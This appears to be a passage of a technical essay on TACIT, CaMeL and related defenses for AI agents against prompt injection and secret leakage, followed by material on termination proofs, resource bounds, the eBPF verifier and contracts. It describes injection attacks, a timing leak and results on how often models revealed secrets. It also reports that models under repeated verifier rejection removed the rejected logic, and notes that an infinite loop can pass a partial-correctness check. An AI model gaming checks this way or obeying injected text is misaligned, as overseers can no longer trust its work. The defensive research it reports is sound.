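Most AI agents act by calling tools, such as sending a request to read a file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT, in which the agent writes short Scala programs instead. TACIT compiles these programs with capture checking and runs only those that pass. A safe mode forbids features that could hide a capability from the type checker, such as unchecked casts. Any agent that supports MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools, can use TACIT.

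TACIT is designed mainly to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model in a document or web page. It is also designed for the possibility that the cloud-hosted model running the agent may itself be working for the attacker. The trusted parts are the compiler, TACIT's library, the system that runs the programs, and optionally a second model on the user's own computer.

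In one of their scenarios, an agent has to compare secret contracts and summarize the changes without revealing the text to the cloud model. A sandbox around the agent doesn't help much, because the agent has permission to read the contracts and to communicate with the cloud model, and the leak consists of passing data from one to the other.

TACIT puts the text of a secret file in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can process the text only through the wrapper's `map` function:

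```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(key => key.length)                // accepted
secret.map(key => { out.write(key); key })   // rejected
```

Unlike Koka's `map`, which accepts functions with any effects, this `map` accepts only pure functions. Odersky and colleagues call the underlying feature local purity, because the rest of the program can still write files and use the network. The length is also secret, so the result of the accepted line is another `Classified` value. For a task that needs a language model, such as a summary, the program passes the wrapped text to the local model and receives a wrapped answer. When the program prints this answer, the user sees the text, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`.

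The type checker enforces only some of these limits. The library hides the printed text and checks file paths while the program runs. WebAssembly could also enforce purity, but each function that handles a secret would need its own sandbox.

### How well the secrets held

The researchers gave agents a software project containing secret API keys (passwords that programs use for online services), a database and classified documents. They combined 12 ordinary user tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, which ranged from instructions hidden in code comments to fake system messages and ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. In 11 further tasks, the user asked for secrets, either directly or by posing as someone with authority. The comparison runs used the same Scala system but left the secrets as ordinary text. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's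 output:

| Model and type of trial | Wrapped secrets | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injection trials | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injection trials | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

Only 3 of the 240 injection attacks succeeded even without protection, so they were a weak test. The malicious requests are more informative, since MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 without the wrapper and in none with it. The argument for the system rests mainly on its design rather than on these small numbers. If the type checker and library work as intended, even a more persuasive attacker can't get the secrets, because the agent has no plain text to reveal.

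### Tracking the data while the program runs

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, controls the flow of data without a static type system. According to TechSpot, it uses two models. A privileged model plans the work as a program in a restricted form of Python without seeing the emails or documents, and a quarantined model reads them but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after seeing little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years.

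Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the address in Ben's latest email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the invoice there. A special interpreter runs the program and records that the address came from an email. It can then block the invoice or ask the user to confirm the address before sending it. If an attacker had put a different address in the email, the user would have to approve that address for the attack to work.

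CaMeL checks the actual address when the program sends data, whereas TACIT's type checker runs before the program does and must cover every value the program might handle. A static check can reject a leak before the program has done anything, but a run-time check can allow one address and block another. Odersky and colleagues object that CaMeL loses track of data once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, and that its version of Python doesn't let programmers define their own functions. They see the two methods as complementary and suggest adding run-time rules to TACIT.

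They compared the systems on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, using their own results for TACIT and published ones for CaMeL. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. In TACIT's one failure, which was harmless, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews into which the attacker had inserted a recommendation for another hotel. The test counted any mention of that other hotel as a success for the attacker.

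The systems differed more in how many of the user's tasks they completed:

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's scores comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for the banking tasks, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT scored 28 points lower than CaMeL on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL failed almost all of the travel tasks, and the researchers don't explain why.

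It is also unclear how much the type checker contributed to TACIT's security here. The published signatures of the functions for sending money and email include no capabilities, and the agent's instructions warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that the compiler may not have blocked calls to these functions inside `map`. The attacks may have failed mainly because the malicious text was inside `Classified` values, where the agent never read it. CaMeL's privileged model has the same protection.

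### Is there no loss in performance?

Odersky and colleagues conclude that agents can write capability-safe code with "no significant loss in task performance". Their main evidence comes from τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. They tested gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, running each task ten times. All three models did slightly better when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way, with gains ranging from 0.8 points for DeepSeek on airline tasks to 3.7 points for gpt-oss-120b on shop tasks. The researchers attribute the gains to the typed results and the compiler's error messages.

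However, this test hardly involves capabilities. In the published list of functions, the one for canceling a reservation takes a reservation number and returns a reservation. Its type requires no capability and doesn't show that the function changes anything. The results show that these models can write typed Scala as well as they can call tools, but not that they can write it as well under tight restrictions.

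SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, is a better test because the agent had to use capabilities to work with files and run commands. MiniMax, the only model tested, fixed 41.7% of the faults with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. The difference of five faults could be chance, but a test of this size could also miss a real loss of several percentage points.

The experiment with the secret files is the most direct comparison, because the agents used Scala both with and without the wrapper. With the wrapper, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks instead of 83.3%, and MiniMax completed 90.0% instead of 88.3%. The wrapper evidently didn't prevent useful work, but it probably didn't make Sonnet more capable either. The researchers suggest that without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

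The restrictions could reduce performance more on AgentDojo, where the agent can't read most of the messages it handles. If its code fails inside `map`, the system also hides the error message in case it reveals a secret. But Odersky and colleagues give no results for the same models without protection, so we can't tell from this comparison how many tasks fail because of the restrictions. On present evidence, the restrictions reduce performance only slightly in ordinary programming and customer service, and their effect is unknown for work in which most of the data is secret.

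Compiling adds little delay. On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs had to be retried, usually only once, and compilation took less than a second once the system had started.

### What gets past the checks

**Code outside the compiler.** A Scala program can request permission through TACIT to run other commands, but the type checker can't analyze what those commands do. An example in the library's documentation requests `pip` and `python`. With that permission, a Python script could read a secret file and print it as ordinary text. The researchers recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. The agent must also have no other tools, because with its usual command line it could read the secrets without writing any Scala.

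*Per-Package Compile Time Sandboxing*, a proposal for the Mojo language, likewise states that its effect checks are not meant to replace run-time sandboxes, which are still needed to set finer permissions and to limit how much of a resource a program uses.

**Exceptions to the rules.** Libraries sometimes need operations that the checker can't approve. One of TACIT's examples is a function that stores earlier results in a hidden table. It changes memory, but callers can notice only a difference in speed. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts it without a check. Calls to code in other languages also go unchecked. Somebody has to review each exception, so it helps to have few of them and to keep them out of model-written code. Flix's levels let a team forbid Java calls and unchecked casts in a particular library. According to Flix, an `unrestricted` library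 can do anything, and merely compiling a program that includes one may expose the user to an attack.

Some effects are too broad to tell a reviewer much. Koka's `io` covers all input and output, shared memory, exceptions, random results and programs that may never finish. A function marked `io` could print a greeting or delete every file, and the reviewer has to read the code to find out which. Flix's advice to library writers is to define their own effects instead of using `IO`. They can put the main code in one package and the handlers that carry out the effects in another, so that a user can review or replace the handlers. Capabilities that grant access to a single folder or server are narrower still. Narrow permissions make declarations longer, but a person needs to read only the declarations at the edge of the program.

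**Misuse of a permitted effect.** Neither a sandbox nor effects and capabilities would stop `settle` from accepting a payment of −50 cents. An agent with permission to send money can also send it to the wrong person. Odersky and colleagues exclude such errors from their guarantee. A host can reduce the damage by checking each request, such as by refusing payments to unknown accounts, but a contract has to cover anything that depends on what the user wanted. Text in a secret document could also cause the local model to write a false summary. The summary would stay secret, but the user might believe it.

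A pure function can't send a secret anywhere, but its running time can reveal one. For example, it can take a long time if the first bit of a key is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. The agent can learn that bit by timing the call, then do the same for each remaining bit. TACIT doesn't protect against this. A system could hide the difference by returning every result after the same fixed delay, but it would need to know the longest time the function could take.

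## Can memory and running time be bounded before the code runs?

Limits on running time are useful for more than hiding how long a secret function takes. A brake controller has to react within milliseconds, and a server that runs strangers' code has to keep any one program from using all the memory. Both need a limit on time or memory, called a resource bound, and the safest kind is one that a tool can establish before the program starts.

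No tool can do this for every program. Suppose somebody wrote a function `halts(program, data)` that always determined correctly whether a program finishes on given data. Anyone could then write:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and finishes at once if `halts` returns false. Either way, `halts` is wrong, so no correct `halts` can exist. This is Turing's result on the halting problem, which the argument for Rice's theorem in the first section relied on.

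Guarantees about running time come in three strengths. The weakest is that the program will end, though it may take too long to be useful. For example, a program might try every set of payments to find one that adds up to exactly 1,000 euros, but 60 payments form more than 10¹⁸ sets. A stronger guarantee is a step bound, which limits the number of steps by a formula in the input size, such as *n* passes for the *n* payments in `settle`. The strongest is a deadline on particular hardware, such as 2 milliseconds for 1,000 payments. A step bound alone doesn't give a deadline, because reading a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as reading it from the processor's cache.

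### Proving that a program ends

The usual proof that a loop ends uses a termination measure, a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller on every pass. Such a number can't fall forever, so the loop must end. In the original `settle`, the number of waiting payments is a termination measure, but it stops being one if the function puts failed payments back on the list.

A programmer who wants retries can give each payment a limited number of tries:

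```python
while payments:
    p = payments.pop()
    if can_pay(p):
        pay(p)
    elif p.tries > 1:
        p.tries -= 1
        payments.insert(0, p)
    else:
        failed.append(p)
```

The measure is now the total number of tries left on all waiting payments. Each pass either removes a payment that had at least one try left, after a success or a final failure, or uses up one try on a retry, so the total always falls. If each of *n* payments starts with three tries, the loop ends after at most 3*n* passes. In Dafny, the writer states such a measure in a `decreases` clause and the solver checks it, though Dafny can often infer simple measures itself.

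Finding a measure can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. For example, a loop can start with a positive whole number and repeat one step until it reaches 1, halving the number if it is even and otherwise multiplying it by 3 and adding 1. Every starting number anyone has tried leads to 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do, so nobody can yet give a measure for this loop.

Termination also matters to people who care only about correct results. Some tools prove only that a function meets its postcondition if it finishes. A function that loops forever then satisfies every postcondition, even an impossible one, so a model could pass the check by writing an infinite loop. Dafny prevents this by requiring termination unless the writer explicitly opts out.

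### Languages in which every program ends

Programmers can avoid separate termination proofs by using a language that accepts only programs whose form guarantees termination. Turner proposed such a discipline in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) and developed it in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). His motive was mathematical, because functional programs look like equations but unrestricted recursion makes ordinary algebra on them unsafe. Seo's *Total functional programming* (2015) gives the example `loop n = 1 + loop n`. Setting *n* to 0 and subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1. A proof assistant that accepted this definition as an equation about numbers could be used to prove anything, which is why Lean, Rocq and Agda check termination.

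The simplest safe form is structural recursion, in which a function calls itself only on a part of its input. Agda's *Termination Checking* uses addition as an example:

```
plus zero    m = m
plus (suc n) m = suc (plus n m)
```

Here `suc n` means the number after *n*. The recursive call uses *n*, which is a part of `suc n`, so the checker can tell from the program's text that the first argument shrinks until it reaches zero. *Data and Codata* (2007) makes the same point with a function that sums a list by calling itself on the list without its first item. A similar function that calls itself on something containing the whole list never returns a result unless the list is empty.

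A simple structural checker rejects some programs that always terminate. Quicksort picks an item from a list, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group by calling itself. The groups are always shorter than the list, but the function builds them afresh, so the checker does not recognize either as part of the input. A reference page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, describes the standard fix, which is to add a counter that starts at the length of the list and falls by one at each level of recursion. The checker accepts the counter as the shrinking argument. The writer must also supply a result for when the counter runs out, even though that never happens.

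The same trick works for any algorithm whose running time has an upper bound that a total program can compute. A total language still can't express some programs, such as an interpreter for all of its own programs. But according to *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, Turner observed that most programs are already either structurally recursive or corecursive, meaning they produce their output piece by piece.

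Corecursion is for programs that shouldn't end, such as servers. Turner separates finite data from codata, which may be infinite, like the stream of a server's replies. For codata, the useful guarantee is that each next piece arrives in finite time.

None of this guarantees a practical running time. A structurally recursive function can compute the 50th Fibonacci number by adding the 49th and 48th, computing each from scratch in the same way. It terminates, but only after about 40 billion calls.

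### Fixed limits in ordinary C

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory writes most of its code in C, whose programs may loop, recurse and allocate memory freely. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten rules for safety-critical code at the laboratory, short enough to remember and precise enough for a tool to check. Three of them limit time and memory:

- The program has no recursion.
- Every loop has a fixed upper limit on its passes, and a tool must be able to prove it easily.
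- The program allocates no memory after it has started up.

If a loop follows a linked list of unknown length, the programmer adds a limit, and the function returns an error if the loop exceeds it. The loop then always ends, but the function may not have finished its work. For a loop that should run forever, such as a scheduler's, Holzmann reverses the rule and asks for a proof that the loop can't end.

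Without allocation, only the stack, where each active function keeps its local variables, can grow while the program runs. A tool can compute its maximum size from the call graph, a diagram of which functions call which. Suppose `main` needs 64 bytes, `settle` 128, `pay` 80, `log` 96 and `format` 512. `main` calls `settle`, which calls either `pay` or `log`, and `log` calls `format`. The deepest chain is `main`, `settle`, `log`, `format`, which needs 64 + 128 + 96 + 512 = 800 bytes. If `format` could call `settle` after an error, this recursion would create a cycle in the graph, and there would be no deepest chain. Holzmann also forbids function pointers, which allow the function being called to be chosen at run time, because a tool may be unable to rule out recursion in code that uses them.

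These rules force the writer to choose sizes in advance. A version of `settle` that follows them might have room for 1,000 failed payments and would need to specify what happens to the 1,001st. Holzmann calls his rules strict, "some might even say draconian", and reports that developers at the laboratory resisted them at first. Programmers must rewrite code to remove every analyzer warning, even a false one, which may be less of an obstacle when a model writes the code.

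### From steps to milliseconds

Synchronous languages such as Lustre build these limits into the language. A Lustre program is a set of equations that the computer evaluates once per tick of a clock. This one keeps a running total:

```
node Total(amount: int) returns (sum: int);
let
  sum = amount -> (pre(sum) + amount);
tel
```

At the first tick, `sum` equals `amount`. At every later tick, it equals its previous value plus the new amount. The program needs to store one number, however long it runs, and does the same small amount of work at each tick. The compiler rejects equations that depend on each other within a tick. Airbus has used SCADE, a commercial tool based on Lustre, for flight control software. The restrictions suit controllers, but a programmer would struggle to write a compiler or a web search in this style.

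Proving that a program will meet a deadline also requires a model of the hardware. A tool for worst-case execution time analysis starts from the compiled program, because the compiler determines which instructions run. It divides the program into blocks without branches and calculates the longest time each could take, given what the cache may contain. It then finds the slowest route through the blocks. For example, if each pass through a loop takes 3 cycles plus either 5 or 12, depending on a test, 100 passes take at most 1,500 cycles. That is 15 microseconds on a processor that runs 100 million cycles per second.

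If the slow branch can run only once, the true maximum is 807 cycles, but the tool's bound will be higher unless it can infer this limit or somebody supplies it. Modern processors widen the gap between the bound and the true maximum because they reorder instructions and predict which branch comes next. On a chip with several cores, a program on one core can also delay another program's memory access. Engineers who need to meet firm deadlines therefore often choose simple processors or keep the other cores idle.

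### Types that carry credits

The methods described so far require the writer to supply a measure or a limit, or to write in a special style. Automatic amortized resource analysis can find a bound on the number of steps with little or no help. Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced it to bound memory use, and Jan Hoffmann and others extended it in Resource Aware ML, a tool for programs written in a large part of the functional language OCaml.

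The idea is to store credits in data and spend them on steps. A type such as L²(A) describes a list of items of type A, each carrying two credits. The function `append(xs, ys)` joins two lists by copying the items of `xs` in front of `ys`. If copying an item costs one step, `append` has this type for any number *p*:

append : L^(*p*+1)(A) × L^*p*(A) → L^*p*(A).

Each item of the first list carries *p* + 1 credits. Copying the item uses one credit, and the other *p* pass to the new item. The function doesn't copy the second list, so each of its items needs only the *p* credits it keeps.

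In `append(append(xs, ys), zs)`, the outer call produces the final result, which needs no credits, so *p* is 0 for that call. Its first argument, which is the result of the inner call, must carry one credit per item, so *p* is 1 for the inner call. Each item of `xs` must then start with two credits and each item of `ys` with one, while `zs` needs none. The bound is 2|xs| + |ys|, where |xs| is the length of `xs`. If `xs` has 3 items and `ys` has 4, this gives 10 steps. The inner call copies 3 items and the outer call copies the 7 in the joined list, so the bound is exact.

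The tool treats the numbers of credits as unknowns. If each item of `xs`, `ys` and the joined list carries *a*, *b* and *r* credits respectively, the conditions are *a* ≥ *r* + 1, *b* ≥ *r* and *r* ≥ 1. A standard solver for linear inequalities finds the smallest solution, so the writer doesn't have to supply an invariant. The result can also show which version of a program takes fewer steps. `append(xs, append(ys, zs))` returns the same list, but its bound is |xs| + |ys|, or 7 steps.

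If a program uses a list twice, it must divide the credits between the two uses, or it could use the same credit twice. This rule resembles linear types but restricts the credits, not the data. For memory, a credit stands for a free memory cell, and a program can regain credits by releasing cells. Researchers have also adapted the method to check that a function takes the same number of steps for every secret input, which would close part of the timing leak described in the previous section.

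The first version of automatic amortized resource analysis could find only bounds that grow in proportion to the input's size. Later versions put credits on pairs or larger groups of items, which gives bounds such as *n*² for an input of size *n*. *Exponential Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) covers exponential bounds, and *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) covers programs with exceptions and effects.

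No version of the analysis can bound every program that has a bound. The tool fails if the running time depends on a fact that the types don't record. A search through a network of web pages ends because it never visits a page twice, but a list type doesn't record how many pages are still unvisited. Mutable data is difficult because two names for one list could each use the same credits. Some bounds are loose. Merge sort takes about *n* log *n* steps, but the polynomial version of the analysis gives a bound that grows with *n*². That bound is sound, but a team that used it to reject programs would reject a good sorting method.

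### The Linux eBPF verifier

The largest system in everyday use that checks termination before running code is probably eBPF, a part of Linux that lets developers load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs filter network packets, record events or enforce security rules. A program that looped forever in the kernel could freeze the machine. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a verifier checks that it will end and that it accesses memory safely.

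The eBPF verifier follows the compiled program one instruction at a time along every path, including both sides of each branch. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how it records facts about each value, for instance that a number lies between 0 and 63, or that a pointer leads into a packet with at least 42 readable bytes. The verifier follows a loop one iteration at a time until the exit condition must hold. If it reaches an instruction again and has already found a more general case safe there, it stops following that path.

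Since 2019, the Linux verifier has rejected a privileged user's program if checking it means processing more than one million instructions, counted over all the paths the verifier explores. A loop of 50 instructions with 1,000 passes uses 50,000 of the million. With 30,000 passes it needs 1.5 million, so the verifier rejects it even though the loop always ends. Branches can use up the limit even faster, because twenty `if` statements in a row create about a million paths unless the verifier can drop most of them. The verifier also normally limits the program's stack to 512 bytes.

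These limits set a fixed maximum instead of a formula, and some programs can exceed it. The kernel function `bpf_loop` repeats a piece of code up to about eight million times without making the verifier follow every pass. Programs that nest these calls still end, but they can execute far more than a million instructions.

Developers spend effort rewriting safe programs that the verifier rejects. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier in popular projects such as Cilium and Katran. In every case, the original program was safe. In 27 cases, developers had split a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, which runs inside the kernel and answers requests for cached data, had to divide their code into seven programs.

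The study of the 72 changes was about safe programs, so it doesn't show how often a rejection is mistaken. Zheng and colleagues collected 235 rejections from questions on Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests. In 191 of them, the program had a fault. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct and the fix was in the compiler, the user's setup or the verifier itself. Kernel tests presumably include programs written to be rejected, so correct programs could make up a larger share of rejections in everyday work.

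One of these programs finds the start of a header in a network packet, using one calculation for IPv4 and another for IPv6, then checks that the header lies inside the packet and reads it. The compiler merged the two calculations, and the verifier no longer recognized the result as a pointer into the packet. It therefore rejected the read, even though the programmer had done the right check on the line before. Many eBPF programs pass only at one optimization level of the compiler, according to the Rex study. A language can avoid some of this by checking the source, as Dafny and Verus do, but then the compiler must be trusted.

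### Models writing eBPF programs

The verifier can be used to test how well models write code under a checked limit on running time. In *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote complete schedulers, the programs that decide which task gets the processor next. The model filled in four files of a fixed project and was given a list of 58 kernel functions it could call. Of 69 attempts in a selection of cases, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 ran but missed their performance target, and 24 succeeded. The final schedulers for all 120 combinations of machine and workload passed the verifier without human edits.

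In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) had models translate 51 existing eBPF programs from C to Rust. The eBPF verifier accepted between 71% and 96% of the translations by ordinary coding agents, depending on the model. It accepted between 92% and 100% when a pipeline returned errors from the compiler, the verifier and other checks to the model.

Zheng and colleagues gave models 75 rejected programs, each with the verifier's log, and allowed one attempt at each repair. The table compares these results, and its last column adds each study's other requirements: a performance target for the schedulers, equivalence and safe coding rules for the translations, and tests of the program's behavior for the repairs.

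| Task | Accepted by the verifier | Also met the other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Write schedulers (Zhang and colleagues) | 83% of attempts | 35% |
| Translate C to Rust, agents alone (Dasu and colleagues) | 71–96% | 4–12% |
| Translate C to Rust, with the pipeline (Dasu and colleagues) | 92–100% | 45–98% |
| Repair, GLM 5.2 (Zheng and colleagues) | 85% | 37% |
| Repair, Qwen3.6 27B (Zheng and colleagues) | 71% | 29% |
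| Repair, Qwen2.5 3B (Zheng and colleagues) | 4% | 0% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because a translator starts from a program that already passes and the schedulers' numbers come from selected runs. But all but the smallest model usually passed the verifier, and most of the remaining failures were in the program's behavior. The very low figures for the unaided translators are partly due to the coding rules, which reject some working programs.

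Satisfying the verifier can make a program worse. Zhang and colleagues observed that after repeated rejections, models added redundant checks, which slow down a scheduler, or removed the logic that the verifier rejected. Their system returns to an earlier version after several failures in a row and gives the model a summary of what to avoid. Better error messages also help, because the verifier's message gives the instruction where the check failed, which may be far from the mistake, and one common message had nine different causes. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the verifier's log with a diagnosis of where the program lost the fact needed to pass the check, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 38 of the 75 programs instead of 22.

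A verified program can still waste time in ways the verifier doesn't measure. For example, each call to a scheduler may end quickly while the scheduler leaves some task waiting indefinitely. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) describes another system for model-written schedulers, which addresses this problem by analyzing schedulers for starved tasks and then testing them in a virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues require the background tasks to keep a set share of their usual speed. Linux also has a watchdog that removes a scheduler if tasks stall and restores the default one.

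A proof of equivalence doesn't guarantee similar running time either. Dasu and colleagues proved 109 of 115 Rust translations equivalent to their originals, assuming that calls to kernel functions succeed and uninitialized memory reads as zero. The Rust versions still had almost three times as many bytes of code on average, which matters when a verifier can do only a limited amount of work. Of the ten translations they timed, nine had longer average running times than their originals, by up to 89%, and one took less than half as long.

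In these experiments, the models had to write code that stayed within a fixed limit. They didn't have to state and prove a formula for its running time, so the results don't show how well a model would do with Resource Aware ML or a deadline.

### A policy language without loops

The eBPF developers added loops because programmers needed them. Amazon's Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what, leaves them out. This policy lets support staff make small refunds:

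```
permit (
  principal in Group::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { resource.amount <= 100 };
```

A policy can compare values and test whether someone belongs to a group, but it can't loop or recurse, so evaluating it always ends. The lack of loops also makes policies easy to analyze, because a tool needs no loop invariants or limit on the number of iterations. The tool can translate two versions of a set of policies into formulas and use an SMT solver to look for a request that the new version allows but the old one denied. If a model edits the policies, the reviewer can look at such a request instead of reading every rule.

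The omission limits what a policy can express. For example, a policy can't add up all the refunds an employee has made this month. The application has to compute the sum and pass it to Cedar, and Cedar's analysis doesn't cover that computation.

### Stopping a program at run time

Metering avoids the halting problem because it doesn't predict how long a program will run. The host gives the program a budget, subtracts from it as the program runs, and stops the program when the budget runs out. Metering therefore works on any program, including one whose running time nobody can bound.

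WebAssembly hosts such as Wasmtime call the budget fuel. Most instructions use one unit, and the program stops with an error when its fuel runs out. Counting fuel slows the program somewhat, but the same program with the same input stops at the same point each time. A timer would stop it after fewer instructions on a slow or busy machine.

Blockchains need this consistency because thousands of computers must agree on the result. On Ethereum, every instruction has a price in gas, and whoever starts a transaction pays for its gas and sets a limit on it. If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes all the transaction's changes but keeps the fee. `settle` would be safer there than in a simple sandbox, because stopping between the debit and the credit would undo the debit.

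Undoing changes protects the data but leaves the work unfinished. In 2016, a game on Ethereum called GovernMental could not pay out its jackpot of about 1,100 ether. The payout first had to clear a list of participants, which had grown so long that clearing it needed more gas than the network allowed in one transaction. A step bound that grew with the length of the list would have shown the developers this risk before they released the game.

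Metering is enough when the host can discard or undo unfinished work, such as a web page's chart or an agent's trial calculation. Manheim was right that the language needn't guarantee that every program of this kind finishes. Stopping other code partway can do harm. A host can't undo a sent email or a robot arm's movement, and a brake controller that stops on time without computing a result has still failed. Such code needs a bound before it runs, and if that bound is a deadline, it must also account for the hardware.

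The methods also work together. The host can use a proved bound to decide how much fuel to provide, and the meter limits the damage if the proof or the bound is wrong. Linux similarly verifies a scheduler and then monitors it while it runs.

### Bounds in the new languages

The languages designed for models focus on correctness and side effects, and do little to limit running time and memory. AILANG can limit a function to three prints, but the function can still run forever without printing. Bosque's recursion markers show a reviewer where a program might not end but don't prove that it ends. Aver replaces loops with recursion, so a reviewer still needs proof that the recursion ends. Wuffs wasn't designed for models, but it does more to limit memory because its code can't allocate any.

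A language that Claude designed includes time limits from the start. *AI Agents* (2026), a post on the blog AkitaOnRails, reports an exercise in which the blogger asked Claude and GPT Codex what would suit a model best. In Claude's sketch, a function that looks up a user carries these annotations:

```
:effects        [db-read http-respond]
:total          true
:latency-budget 50ms
```

The blogger then had Claude write a prototype compiler, named PACT, and published it untested. The sketch describes `:total` as a compiler's guarantee that the function won't crash or loop forever. A compiler could check this for the function's own code by the methods above. It could not prove the 50-millisecond limit from the program's text, because the function queries a database whose response time may depend on a network and on how many other people are using it. A host could enforce the limit by giving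 up after 50 milliseconds, but the function would then need a result for that case. The sketch lists results for the user, an unknown ID and an invalid ID, but none for a database that doesn't answer in time.

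## Do contracts in the code say what was wanted?

No checker would have flagged the case missing from Claude's sketch, because a checker only compares code with its contract. It can't determine whether the contract covers everything the person responsible cares about.

### From a postcondition to a formula

A function that returns the larger of two numbers is small enough to check by hand. In Dafny:

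```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a && r >= b
  ensures r == a || r == b
{
  if a >= b { r := a; } else { r := b; }
}
```

The tool works backward from the postcondition. For a piece of code *S* and a condition *Q*, the weakest precondition wp(*S*, *Q*) is the least demanding condition that must hold before *S* runs for *S* to end with *Q* true. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1975. `Max` needs only two rules, in which ⇒ means "implies":

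wp(*r* := *e*, *Q*) = *Q* with *e* in place of *r*

wp(if *c* then *S* else *T*, *Q*) = (*c* ⇒ wp(*S*, *Q*)) and (not *c* ⇒ wp(*T*, *Q*)).

For example, if *r* ≥ 10 must hold after *r* := *x* + 1, then *x* + 1 ≥ 10 must hold before it. For `Max`, *Q* is the whole postcondition:

*r* ≥ *a* and *r* ≥ *b* and (*r* = *a* or *r* = *b*).

In the branch that returns *a*, the tool replaces *r* with *a* and gets *a* ≥ *a* and *a* ≥ *b* and (*a* = *a* or *a* = *b*). Everything except *a* ≥ *b* is always true. The program enters this branch only if *a* ≥ *b*, so the tool has to prove *a* ≥ *b* ⇒ *a* ≥ *b*. In the other branch, the same steps leave *b* ≥ *a*, and the tool has to prove *a* < *b* ⇒ *b* ≥ *a*. Both statements, which are called proof obligations, hold for all integers, so the function meets its contract. If the function had a precondition, the tool could use it in both proofs. A function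 with a loop would also need an invariant.

As in the first section, the tool gives the SMT solver the opposite of what it wants to prove. For the branch that returns *b*, the formula is

*a* < *b* and not (*b* ≥ *a* and *b* ≥ *b* and (*b* = *a* or *b* = *b*)).

Z3 returns `unsat`, so no integers satisfy the formula and the obligation holds. Suppose the writer had typed `a <= b` in the test by mistake. The formula for the branch that returns *a* would then have solutions, and Z3 would return `sat` with values such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The tool would report which postcondition fails and on which branch, and calling `Max(0, 1)` would confirm the fault by returning 0. If Z3 reaches neither result, the writer can't tell whether the program is wrong or the proof is difficult.

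### The same contract in Lean and at run time

In a proof assistant such as Lean, somebody has to supply the proof:

```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int := if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem larger_ok (a b : Int) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The command `split` divides the proof into the two branches, and `omega` proves each by integer arithmetic. The obligations are the same as in Dafny, but a Dafny user has to trust that Z3 is right when it answers `unsat`. In Lean, `omega` has to produce a proof that Lean's small trusted checker accepts, so a bug in `omega` can't make a false theorem pass. If a step fails, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and the writer has to work out whether it is false or needs another step.

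A programmer can also skip the proof and check the contract while the program runs:

```python
def checked_max(a, b):
    r = larger(a, b)
    assert r >= a and r >= b
    assert r == a or r == b
    return r
```

A run-time check works for any condition that a program can compute, and it can also catch faults in the compiler or the hardware. However, it covers only the calls that are made, and it stops the program when it finds a fault. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) uses a fuller version in which a call that breaks a precondition gets a different error, so that the caller's mistakes don't look like faults in the function. It then gives the same assertions to CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program fails, so the assertions also help to find faults before the program is put to use.

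### A maximum of 3 and 5 that equals 1000

Suppose the writer of `Max` leaves out the second postcondition and requires only that the result is at least *a* and at least *b*. Dafny then also accepts this body:

```dafny
if a >= b { r := a + 995; } else { r := b + 995; }
```

The function returns 1000 for 3 and 5. The proof is correct because the contract requires only that the result be at least *a* and at least *b*, which 1000 is, and similar reasoning covers all other integers. Adding the condition that the result is *a* or *b* repairs the contract, because only 5 then satisfies it for 3 and 5.

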